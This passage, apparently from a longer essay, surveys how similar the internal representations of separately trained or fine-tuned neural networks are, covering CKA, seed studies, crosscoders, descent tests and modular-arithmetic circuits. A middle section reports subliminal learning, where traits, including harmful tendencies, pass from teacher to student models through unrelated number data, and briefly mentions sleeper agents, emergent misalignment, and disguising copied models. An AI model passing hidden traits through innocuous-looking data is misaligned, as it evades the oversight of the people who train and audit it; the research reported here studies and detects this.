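Kornblith and colleagues also showed that CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. They regard this as an advantage, because these are the directions that different seeds tend to share. But this weighting can also hide differences between networks. For example, two networks, E and F, might have two units each. The first unit in both separates cats from dogs, while the second responds to long fur in E and to photographs taken indoors in F. After centring, their activations are as follows.

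| Photograph | First unit in E and F | Second unit in E | Second unit in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired cat, indoors | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Short-haired cat, outdoors | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Long-haired dog, outdoors | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Short-haired dog, indoors | −3 | −1 | 1 |

The two second units have a correlation of zero, but CKA is 1,296 / 1,312, or 0.99. The second unit's signal is weak, but it might still matter a great deal, because the next layer can multiply it by a large weight. E would then make mistakes about unusually furry dogs, and F about dogs on sofas.

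CKA can also be low when two networks compute the same function. If we divide the incoming weights and constant of E's first unit by three and multiply its outgoing weights by three, the unit's activations shrink to a third of their size, but the larger outgoing weights cancel this out. The network still gives exactly the same answer to every photograph. Yet CKA between the old and new versions of E is only 0.78, which is lower than its value for two networks that detect different things.

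As with the colour networks, a high score may also reflect little more than the labels. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, shared only about ten dimensions in the 64-unit layer just before the output. CKA does not show how similar the networks were in the lower-variance dimensions.

One sanity check is a weak basis for choosing a measure. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for measures of this kind, applies six tests to 24 of them, using networks that process images, language and graphs (points joined by links). It is partly meant to help researchers choose a measure for a particular domain, architecture or application. This fits Boyle's view that the right classification depends on one's purpose. CKA may be a good choice for predicting which photographs two networks will treat as similar, but it is a worse one for predicting whether they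 will make the same mistakes about furry dogs.

### What it takes to line two networks up

The studies so far used different measures on different networks, so their results are hard to compare. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) applied three kinds of matching to the same networks. The most flexible predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other. The second can only rotate or reflect one network's activations as a whole, and the third can only reorder its units. The score for each is the correlation between the first network's transformed activations and the second network's activations, on photographs that were not used to find the transformation.

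Researchers trained four types of convolutional network on ImageNet with different seeds, then tried to match representations across seeds by reordering units, by rotation, and by arbitrary weighted sums. With all three methods, the match was closest in the early layers and worsened with depth. Rotation did almost as well as arbitrary weighted sums, so most of the difference between seeds that weighted sums could remove was a difference in orientation. Reordering did worse, but still much better than chance.

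They describe the deeper layers as significantly aligned, with scores above 0.5. This need not contradict Wang and colleagues, because a correlation of 0.5 means that one network accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. A unit reconstructed that poorly would fail a strict test. The deeper layers are clearly related, but someone who has found a fur direction in one network should not expect an exact copy of it in the other.

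Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether the similarity between networks extends to individual units. They randomly rotated one network's activations and then looked for the best reordering again. If networks from different seeds shared only an overall arrangement, the rotation should not change the score. In the convolutional networks, it almost always lowered it. Across the layers of ResNet18, for example, scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. This suggests that the same features tended to have their own units in networks from different seeds.

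In vision transformers, which process images with the transformer architecture used in most language models, random rotation had no effect. Networks trained from different seeds still had similar arrangements, but they did not share the same axes. Whether similar histories lead to the same units therefore depends on the architecture. Someone moving a direction from one vision transformer to another would first have to find the rotation between them.

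Most of the similarity appeared during the first pass through the training data, long before the networks reached their best accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that most of it comes from the statistics of the images and the constraints of the architecture rather than from the final solution to the task. They found the same timing in networks trained without labels, which supports their conclusion. But one pass through ImageNet includes more than a million photographs, and the training objective shapes the weights throughout. They acknowledge that they did not find out when during the first pass the networks became similar, and that their measures may have missed later changes.

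Changing the task would give stronger evidence about its role. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) compares models that were trained on one, two or three tasks and had no tasks in common. Models trained on more tasks had more similar representations, with CKA levelling off at around 0.85 in most of the layers examined, and their representations varied less between seeds. Models trained on a single task were also accurate, so high accuracy alone did not make their representations similar. This suggests that the training objective matters more than the timing evidence implies, at least for the seven tasks used.

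### Language models trained on many seeds

Large language models are expensive to train, so developers usually train each one only once. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) made it easier to compare seeds by releasing 45 new training runs of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Together with the five existing runs, these provide ten seeds at each of five sizes. The models range from 14 million to 410 million weights, which makes them very small by current standards.

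Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the training text. The software shuffled whole documents before cutting the text into sequences of equal length, so each run saw different sequences made from the same documents. Researchers therefore cannot use these runs to separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the data order.

On multiple-choice tests, models of the same size had similar accuracy whatever their seed, apart from two runs. They often disagreed about individual questions, though. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

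κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two models with different seeds give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. The early peak is probably misleading, because the models may all have started with the same wrong default answers.

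The two exceptions were both among the ten largest models. Their training became unstable and their accuracy dropped sharply. Their training recipe differed from that of the other eight only in the seed, so someone who knew only the recipe would have expected all ten to turn out alike.

van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information from the models' activations, such as whether a word is a noun or who "she" refers to. The probes did about equally well across seeds, which led to the conclusion that representations remain similar across seeds. The evidence is really about content, or at least about what information is available. Two models could both carry information about nouns in completely different directions. The experiment did measure angles between directions, but only between successive snapshots of the same run.

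Kapoor and colleagues directly compared the activations of several seeds of the 160-million-weight Pythia model on a set of test sentences. As in the vision networks, rotating the activations lined up the models almost as well as taking arbitrary weighted sums of them, and reordering them did worse. Alignment was high in all layers, and layers at similar depths matched best. Alignment peaked after the models had read 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then levelled off or fell slightly, although the models kept improving until they had read 300 billion.

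The models' predictions followed a different course. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five Pythia seeds at each size and compared the probabilities they gave to every possible next token. The measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical. If one model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51, using natural logarithms.

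For the first 16 steps, every model treated all tokens as about equally likely, and the divergence between models hardly changed. Between steps 16 and 256 the models became much more alike, as they all learned how common each token is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding words, even though every model was getting better at predicting the text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended up about as different from each other as they had been at the start.

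The largest models reconverged even though their five seeds included one of the two unstable runs, which probably made them look less alike. Size therefore seems to increase agreement between seeds in these models, as width did in the image classifiers. Agreement between seeds was high on common tokens and on words like "the" and "of", and lower on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the seeds were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. Here too the histories were equally similar throughout, but "the" appears constantly in the training data and a rare noun only a few times, and having less evidence about a word leaves more room for the seed to make a difference.

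These differences are in the models' outputs. The internal alignment that Kapoor and colleagues measured changed differently, peaking around step 4,000 or 5,000 while the larger models' predictions were still slowly converging. Researchers therefore can't use agreement in predictions as a simple substitute for comparing representations.

Networks trained from different random seeds can differ in how a structure develops as well as in the result. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how one language model, trained from four different seeds, organises patterns in text. The overall shape was very similar in all four networks, and each had a protruding group of spacing tokens, nicknamed the "spacing fin". But in two of the networks, the fin did not go through a developmental stage seen in the other two. The paper does not identify the cause.

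### Unfamiliar inputs

All of these comparisons depend on which inputs the researchers choose, because two networks can have closely matching representations on familiar photographs but not on unfamiliar ones. Kapoor and colleagues repeated their comparison on 17 sets of images that differed from the ImageNet training photographs. The early layers of their convolutional networks remained about as similar across networks as before, but the later layers became less similar. The later layers tended to differ most on the image sets where the networks lost the most accuracy.

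In 2020, McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern in the answers of language models. They took BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a specific task) 100 separate times. The 100 models performed almost identically on test items like the ones they had trained on, but performance on unfamiliar kinds of items varied widely from model to model.

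Those 100 models all started from the same pretrained BERT and were then trained similarly, so they had more history in common than the separately trained networks did. They still disagreed on unfamiliar items. This evidence comes only from their answers, so it doesn't show whether their internal representations had also diverged, or whether they still shared most of what they inherited from BERT and had only learned to use it differently.

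## Models descended from one earlier model

McCoy and colleagues made their 100 models by copying all of BERT's weights and adjusting each copy. Developers make chat models in much the same way. They train a base model to predict text, copy it, and fine-tune the copy to answer questions. Two models made from one base model are the closest equivalent in machine learning to a bat's wing and a human arm, which both descend from the limb of a common ancestor.

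Copying also makes it much easier to match parts between networks. Suppose someone fine-tunes the cat and dog classifier twice, once on photographs of foxes and wolves and once on drawings. Unit 17 in both new networks began as unit 17 in the old one, and the fur direction began as the same 100 numbers. A researcher therefore knows where to look for each in both networks, which isn't true of networks that started from different seeds. But further training may have changed what the unit and the direction represent.

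### What keeps a trait the same

Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, describe several problems with defining homology by ancestry. One is that the line of descent connecting two traits is nearly always broken, because almost every trait develops anew in each individual, as when a bat grows a wing using the means it inherited. Another is that ancestry doesn't explain how a trait remains the same trait when evolution has changed it beyond recognition.

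As a solution, they borrow the concept of a character identity mechanism from the biologist Günter Wagner and his co-authors James DiFrisco and Alan Love. This is a developmental mechanism that determines which trait an animal grows, while other mechanisms determine the trait's size, shape or colour. In insects, one such mechanism involves the gene Ultrabithorax. If researchers switch the gene off, a forewing grows where the hindwing should be. The mechanism must be the only way the trait can develop. Animals in which it fails therefore lack the trait and are likely to die early, so evolution tends to preserve the mechanism.

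Krickel and Goddu propose that two cognitive capacities are the same if and only if the same mechanism produces them, where the mechanism includes learning. Their example is episodic memory, the ability to recall particular events along with where and when they happened. Humans, monkeys and rodents all forget their earliest life, and the young of all three cannot move around by themselves at first. Krickel and Goddu take from Glenberg and Hayes the hypothesis that independent movement tunes the brain cells that represent places, and that memory for events depends on this tuning. If so, the shared mechanism would be a reason to treat episodic memory in these species as one capacity. They admit that the tuning is probably not sufficient for episodic memory, and that other capacities probably need it too.

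The account only partly fits fine-tuned networks. A descendant network inherits the trait itself without having to develop it again, so the objection about broken lines of descent does not apply, and ancestry alone works better for these networks than for animals.

The developmental part adds less. Pretraining produced the fur direction once, and both descendants have a copy of it. Their fur directions therefore have the same developmental origin, even if fine-tuning has since turned one of them into a direction for whiskers. In animals, the mechanism has to work again in every generation and selection removes the failures, whereas nothing in fine-tuning on drawings tests whether the network can still detect fur.

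If training on the same photographs with the same objective counts as one mechanism, the account implies that the fur directions in separately seeded networks are the same trait, even though no ancestor had it. Krickel and Goddu would probably resist this, since they present the developmental account as a supplement to ancestry, and the mechanisms themselves are supposed to be traceable through evolution. Without that restriction, their view comes close to Boyle's remark as she worded it, which requires only a *similar* learning history. The account also suggests an experiment like the one on Ultrabithorax, in which researchers would remove every furry animal from the pretraining photographs and see whether a fur direction still forms.

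### A preference passed on through numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, provides evidence that common descent matters. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment in four steps. The researchers first give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The teacher then answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of random numbers. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on those requests and answers, and then ask the student about its favourite animal.

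When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, according to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, the Spanish news agency EFE's report on the *Nature* paper. A student whose teacher had no favourite animal named the owl 12 per cent of the time. Cloud and colleagues found similar increases for ten animals and trees. Students of teachers with harmful tendencies sometimes encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student derived from the same model.

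Other researchers have reproduced the effect on openly available models. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. The student of a teacher that preferred cats chose the cat in 91.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 2.9 per cent for a control student and 3.1 per cent before fine-tuning.

Still, common descent doesn't guarantee the effect. Cloud and colleagues' Qwen students picked up preferences for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt found that a teacher given its preference only through a system prompt passed it on to a meaningful degree in just one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues studied LoRA, a training method that freezes the inherited weights and trains a small addition to them,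 whose rank limits how complex the change can be. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student, fine-tuned under Qwen's usual prompt, named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers under that prompt but in only 12.9 per cent without it. The original model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent.

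### Why a shared start helps

The mathematics of a single small training step explains much of this. Let θ stand for all the weights in a network, and suppose that teacher and student both start at θ₀. The teacher moves to θ₀ + D, where D is small. Both networks then receive some unrelated inputs, and f(θ) is the list of their outputs. J is the table of sensitivities at the start, with one row for each output and one column for each weight, so each entry is how fast an output changes as a weight changes. The teacher's outputs have therefore changed by about

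f(θ₀ + D) − f(θ₀) ≈ JD

The student trains to reduce the squared error ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + D)‖². From θ₀, the direction that reduces it fastest is

J′(f(θ₀ + D) − f(θ₀)) ≈ J′JD

where J′ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the student moves the teacher's way, we take the inner product of the two movements, multiplying them weight by weight and adding up:

D′J′JD = (JD)′(JD) = ‖JD‖²

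A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs, in which case the student does not move. This holds whatever the inputs are about.

If a network has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and D = (1, 0), then JD is 1 and the student moves along (1, 2). This direction has an inner product of 1 with D, so the student moves towards the teacher, but it also changes the second weight, which is unchanged in the teacher. At (0.2, 0.4), the student's output has risen by 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and matches the teacher's, so training stops. Its distance from the teacher has fallen only from 1 to 0.89. With a second input whose sensitivities are (1, −2), the two updates would add up to (2, 0), and the student would move straight towards the teacher.

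This argument does not hold if the student starts from different parameters. Suppose its output begins at the same value, but its sensitivities are (−1, 2). It then moves along (−1, 2), and the inner product of that direction with D is −1. Another starting point might give a positive inner product, but this is not guaranteed.

A student can also move towards the teacher without acquiring its trait. If D was a single small step of training on the trait, the student's first step can't make it worse at the trait, to a first approximation. This isn't guaranteed if the teacher took many steps. Suppose a trait's strength is the first weight minus the second, and both models start at (0, 0). A teacher that moves to (1, 0) gains 1, but a student that moves to (0.2, 0.4) loses 0.2, even though it is now closer to the teacher.

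Zhang and Chen (2026) stress in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the result applies only to the student's first step, because J changes as the student moves. In their small networks, the student's accuracy rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of shared starting weights using a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten digit outputs and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher network learned to classify digits, and a student network was then trained on random noise to copy only the teacher's extra outputs. When the student had the same starting weights as the teacher, it classified 75.16 per cent of real digits correctly, although it had never seen one, compared with 9.52 per cent when the starting weights differed, which is about what guessing would give. The student's training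 steps were only weakly and noisily aligned with those that would have improved its digit classification, but with shared starting weights the alignment was consistently positive, so the small improvements accumulated.

A student that starts from the same network as its teacher picks up a change in the teacher only if the outputs it copies reveal that change. Zhang and Chen trained one network on both digits and clothing, then made a teacher from it that confused trousers with sandals. Students started from the same original network but copied only the teacher's digit outputs. With a narrow network, the students picked up about 41 per cent of the confusion, but with two convolutional networks they picked up almost none.

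### How much history has to be shared

In a language model, a link between owls and certain numbers is presumably an accident of the weights, since nothing in ordinary text requires it. If training on similar data does not produce the link, two networks must start out very alike to share it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues on these grounds, without reference to what the weights represent, that teacher and student need the same starting weights.

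Blank and colleagues give a related explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). A system prompt about owls has much the same effect on the teacher as adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its activations. The student learns to add a similar vector. Part of the vector is specific to the model and affects the model's answers to unrelated requests. Steering a model with its own vector made it better at predicting what it had written under the prompt. Using a vector from a different model worked less reliably, but it did work between OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which are from the same family.

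Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animal without using a teacher model. They trained the models on uniformly random numbers but left selected numbers out of the training objective. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders within one training recipe. Their note is preliminary, but it supports the idea that these links between numbers and animals are largely accidental.

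Even so, a shared start is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the parts of the learning history separately. They used Pythia models, including runs that began from the same random weights but were trained on the text in a different order, and OLMo models trained on different collections of text. For each pairing, they trained many students on a teacher's numbers under varied settings. The table gives the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

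| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: text collection only | 48% | 3.4 |
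| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was distinguishable from chance in every row, but it was by far the strongest when both models came from the same trained model. Two runs that start from the same random weights also have a common ancestor, but one that had not learned anything. Sharing random weights helped noticeably in Pythia but not at all in OLMo, where sharing the text collection seems to have mattered slightly more. The effect of a common ancestor therefore depends on how much it had learned before the two models separated.

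The sizes of these effects may not carry over to other settings. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text. But experiments on larger models show a similar gap between students that share the teacher's base model and students that don't. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama student named the cat in a few per cent of its answers after training on a Qwen teacher's numbers, compared with 57 to 80 per cent for a Qwen student trained on the same numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested skill at counting letters, and students built on the teacher's base model gained 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent after training on the teacher's answers, compared with 9.3 per cent for its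 control, though it reached 80.9 per cent when trained on the task directly.

Results from Tang and colleagues appear to contradict these findings. When they gave students the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of its numbers, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. But the probabilities include those for animal names, so the student could learn the preference more or less directly. In a related experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names eliminated almost all transfer from a smaller Pythia to a larger one, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

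Transfer is also an imperfect measure of shared representation because sharing is mutual, while transfer can be much stronger in one direction than the other. In the experiments with full probabilities, the 160-million-weight Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Snapshots from a single training run also differ in how well they teach and how well they learn. A weak result may therefore mean only that the teacher is poor at passing on traits or the student is poor at acquiring them.

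*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) provides more direct evidence of shared vehicles. It reports identifying a student's new trait from the changes to its weights alone. The method compares those changes with directions for words in the base model, so it would be unlikely to work if fine-tuning had moved those directions far.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing features between two models. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it takes activations from both models and produces one list of feature strengths for the pair, with two directions for each feature. If bⱼ is feature j's direction in a base model and cⱼ its direction in the chat model made from it, the crosscoder rebuilds their activations as

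ĥ(base) = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

ĥ(chat) = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Training reduces the sum of both reconstruction errors and a penalty of λfⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) for each feature. If bⱼ shrinks to zero but cⱼ does not, feature j contributes only to the chat model, and researchers label it "chat-only". They label a feature "base-only" in the opposite case.

These comparisons matter because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that comparing base models with their fine-tuned descendants has revealed the mechanisms behind emergent misalignment and "sleeper agents". In emergent misalignment, narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly much more widely. A sleeper agent is a model that misbehaves only when a trigger appears.

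*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder et al., 2025) describes two ways a feature can be mislabeled as chat-only, and so appear to have been added by fine-tuning.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature for requests that a model should refuse contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, with a strength of 1 and λ at 0.5. Training gives each model's direction the length x that minimizes (true contribution − x)² + 0.5x. The best x is 0.25 below the true contribution, or zero if that would be negative, so the chat model's direction gets a length of 0.75 and the base model's gets 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, even though it also contributes 0.2 to the base model's activations.

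The other, latent decoupling, can happen even when the feature is strong in both models. The crosscoder might use one "refuse this" feature for the chat model but rebuild the same signal in the base model from separate features for weapons, drugs and fraud, which leaves the base direction of "refuse this" at zero.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes an opposite bias, citing earlier work that found standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features in preference to exclusive ones. The paper's version reserves part of the dictionary for each model alone, and it isolated exclusive features better. The number of shared features in a crosscoder's dictionary is therefore poor evidence of how much a chat model has kept from its base model. Because the chat model inherited its axes from the base model, a researcher who finds a chat-only direction can check it by looking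 along the same direction in the base model.

### Inferring descent from the weights

Boyle suggests inferring shared representations from similar learning histories. Developers sometimes need to make the reverse inference, for example to find out whether a competitor's model is an unacknowledged copy of theirs.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues test the hypothesis that two models began from independent random weights. Their method makes artificial copies of one model, each of which would have been as likely as the original if the hypothesis were true, and checks whether the original is more similar to the other model than the copies are.

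Reordering units is one way to make such copies. Take two cat and dog classifiers and shuffle the middle units of one of them 999 times, along with their weights. After each shuffle, compare the networks position by position, unit 1 with unit 1 and so on. If the networks started separately, the original order is just one more random order, and the chance that it gives the best match is about one in 1,000. If one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other, unit 17 probably still resembles unit 17, and the original order will win easily. With n copies, of which k match at least as well as the original, the p-value is

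p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

or 0.001 if none of the 999 does.

The test works whatever data the models were trained on, because nothing leads separately initialized networks to put even identical features in the same positions. It therefore detects a trace of descent that parallel training almost never leaves. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 openly available models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent. The tests remained effective after substantial fine-tuning.

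But someone can shuffle a copy's units to hide it. For such cases, Zhu and colleagues propose another test, which first matches the hidden activations of the two models. It is designed to work even if someone has disguised the copy or changed its architecture, and it can show which components were copied.

*REEF* (2024) introduced a fingerprint based on representations instead of weights. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), the method gives two models the same inputs and computes CKA between their activations. The survey says that fine-tuning, pruning (removing weights) and merging models can defeat fingerprints based on weights. Another advantage of CKA is that shuffling or rotating the units doesn't change it.

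A high CKA is weaker evidence of descent because CKA ignores where each feature sits, and matching positions are a good sign of copying. Kornblith and colleagues' widest networks had scores near 1 despite their different seeds, so two large models with the same architecture, trained separately on much the same data, could look related, especially on familiar inputs. A test for descent based on CKA needs a threshold set by comparison with models that are known to be unrelated but had very similar training. If those unrelated models are smaller than the models being tested, or had different data, the threshold may be too low.

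Distillation is a harder case. If a Llama model is trained on a Qwen model's answers, its weights do not derive from the Qwen model's, so an accurate test of starting weights should classify the two as independent. Millikan might still count them as historically related, because something like copying occurred between them. A developer who wants to know whether a competitor copied its model's *behaviour* would need a different test.

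Training records can also be wrong. The PolyPythias collection includes some models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that these models had not used different seeds for those weights, and had to train replacements. Anyone who had relied on the label would have mistaken two runs with the same starting weights for runs with different ones.

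## Small networks trained on modular addition

Similarity scores do not show how a network gets from its input to its answer. If the task is small enough, researchers can work out the whole calculation and check whether another network does the same one. They often use modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so on a twelve-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. The number of hours on the clock, called the modulus, can be any whole number.

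The network receives two numbers as bare symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. Training usually gives each symbol an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network uses. The network then scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

Networks trained on modular addition often "grok", meaning that they get all the training sums right early on but fail on new sums until much later, when their accuracy on those suddenly rises. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had grokked addition with a modulus of 113. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), they divided its training into three phases, memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. A network's learning history should therefore include how long it was trained, because two snapshots of one training run can both get every training sum right even though one relies on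 memorized answers and the other on a general method.

### The clock

Nanda and colleagues found that their network added numbers by adding angles. To do this on a twelve-hour clock, place the numbers 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with 0 at 0 degrees. Each number's embedding contains its two coordinates on the circle, the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 9 is at 270 degrees, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.5). Two school formulas give the coordinates of the summed angle:

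cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 and 5, the first coordinate is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The network scores a possible answer at angle C by multiplying each of the new point's coordinates by the answer's matching coordinate and adding the products. The score is cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours and −1 for the number opposite.

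The right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours, so networks usually use several circles at once. On a circle with a frequency of 5, each number is five places on from the last, so 0, 1 and 2 are at 0, 150 and 300 degrees. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on another.

### The pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second method. It starts from the same circles, but the network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The numbers 1 and 3 are at 30 and 90 degrees, so their midpoint is (0.43, 0.75), which is at 60 degrees and 0.87 from the centre. Their sum, 4, is at 120 degrees, twice the midpoint's angle.

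Doubling also works when the sum passes 12. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is at 210 degrees, and twice that is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees. All pairs that sum to 2 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, at either 30 or 210 degrees. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues named the method the pizza.

A network can double the angle approximately using only absolute values. If the midpoint is (x, y), it computes

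u = |x| − |y|

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 1 and 3, u is −0.32 and v is 0.61. The point (u, v) is at 117 degrees, and the nearest number is 4. Units that turn negative totals into zero can easily compute absolute values, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The trained networks used a more complicated version of the same idea.

The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods give answer c the following scores:

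clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 0 and 6, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, so every answer scores zero. The same happens for 1 and 7, although their sum is 8 rather than 6, so a single circle can't separate these cases.

Using several circles helps, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. Using a modulus of 59, Zhong and colleagues found that a pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when they cut its embeddings down to one circle, and 91.4 per cent with three circles. A clock network with three circles got all of them right.

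### Switching between the methods

Zhong and colleagues shifted networks between the clock and pizza methods by changing the attention mechanism. In a transformer, attention determines how much each input contributes to the next step. It multiplies information from each input by a weight that itself depends on the inputs, so the network can use it to multiply one input by another, as the clock method requires. If the weights are constant, attention can't do this, and the absolute values used in the pizza method are easier to compute.

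They mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions:

attention = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low values of α and the clock algorithm at high values. The transition was sharp and occurred at a higher α in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width improves the other layers more than it improves attention.

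Both kinds of network answered every test sum correctly, and both methods start by placing the numbers on circles, so neither accuracy nor the embeddings can show which method a network uses. Zhong and colleagues therefore used two other measures.

- *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a score responds to small changes in the first embedding and in the second. In the pizza the responses are the same, because the network only uses the average of the two. In the clock they generally differ, because the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The measure was 99.37 per cent for their example of a pizza network and 33.36 per cent for their example of a clock.
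- *Distance irrelevance* is the typical spread of the right answers' scores among sums with the same difference a − b, divided by their spread among all sums. It is low if the difference explains most of the variation, as the pizza's extra factor implies. The pizza example had a value of 0.17 and the clock 0.85.

They also checked the formulas directly. With only one circle left in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

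The experiment varied one part of the learning history while the task and the training objective stayed the same. Networks with α at 0 and at 1 have noticeably different histories, so it is unsurprising that they differ. The sharpness of the transition is harder to reconcile with Boyle's suggestion. Two networks just either side of it have nearly identical histories but may use different methods, while two networks far apart on the same side use the same one. Whether two networks share a method here depends on whether the difference between their histories crosses the boundary, rather than on how similar the histories are.

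This pattern covers only some of the networks. About 34 per cent of the accurate one-layer transformers had embeddings that met the strict test for circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed study of these for later. Some networks also seem to be hybrids, which apply the clock algorithm to some circles and the pizza algorithm to others.

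### Same method, different parts

Clock arithmetic is an example of a mathematical group, roughly a set of moves that can be combined and undone. Turning a dial by some number of hours is such a move, and so is reordering five cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the moves of seven groups, including clock arithmetic modulo 113 and modulo 118.

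They argue that all their networks used a generalized form of the clock. The network assigns each move a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two moves' matrices gives the matrix of the combined move. On the twelve-hour clock, the matrix for 9 rotates by 270 degrees, the matrix for 5 rotates by 150, and their product rotates by 60. To score a possible answer, the network multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes the answer, then adds the numbers on the diagonal. The total is largest for the right answer, because undoing it leaves no movement. For the clock, the total is 2 cos(A + B − C), twice the score given earlier.

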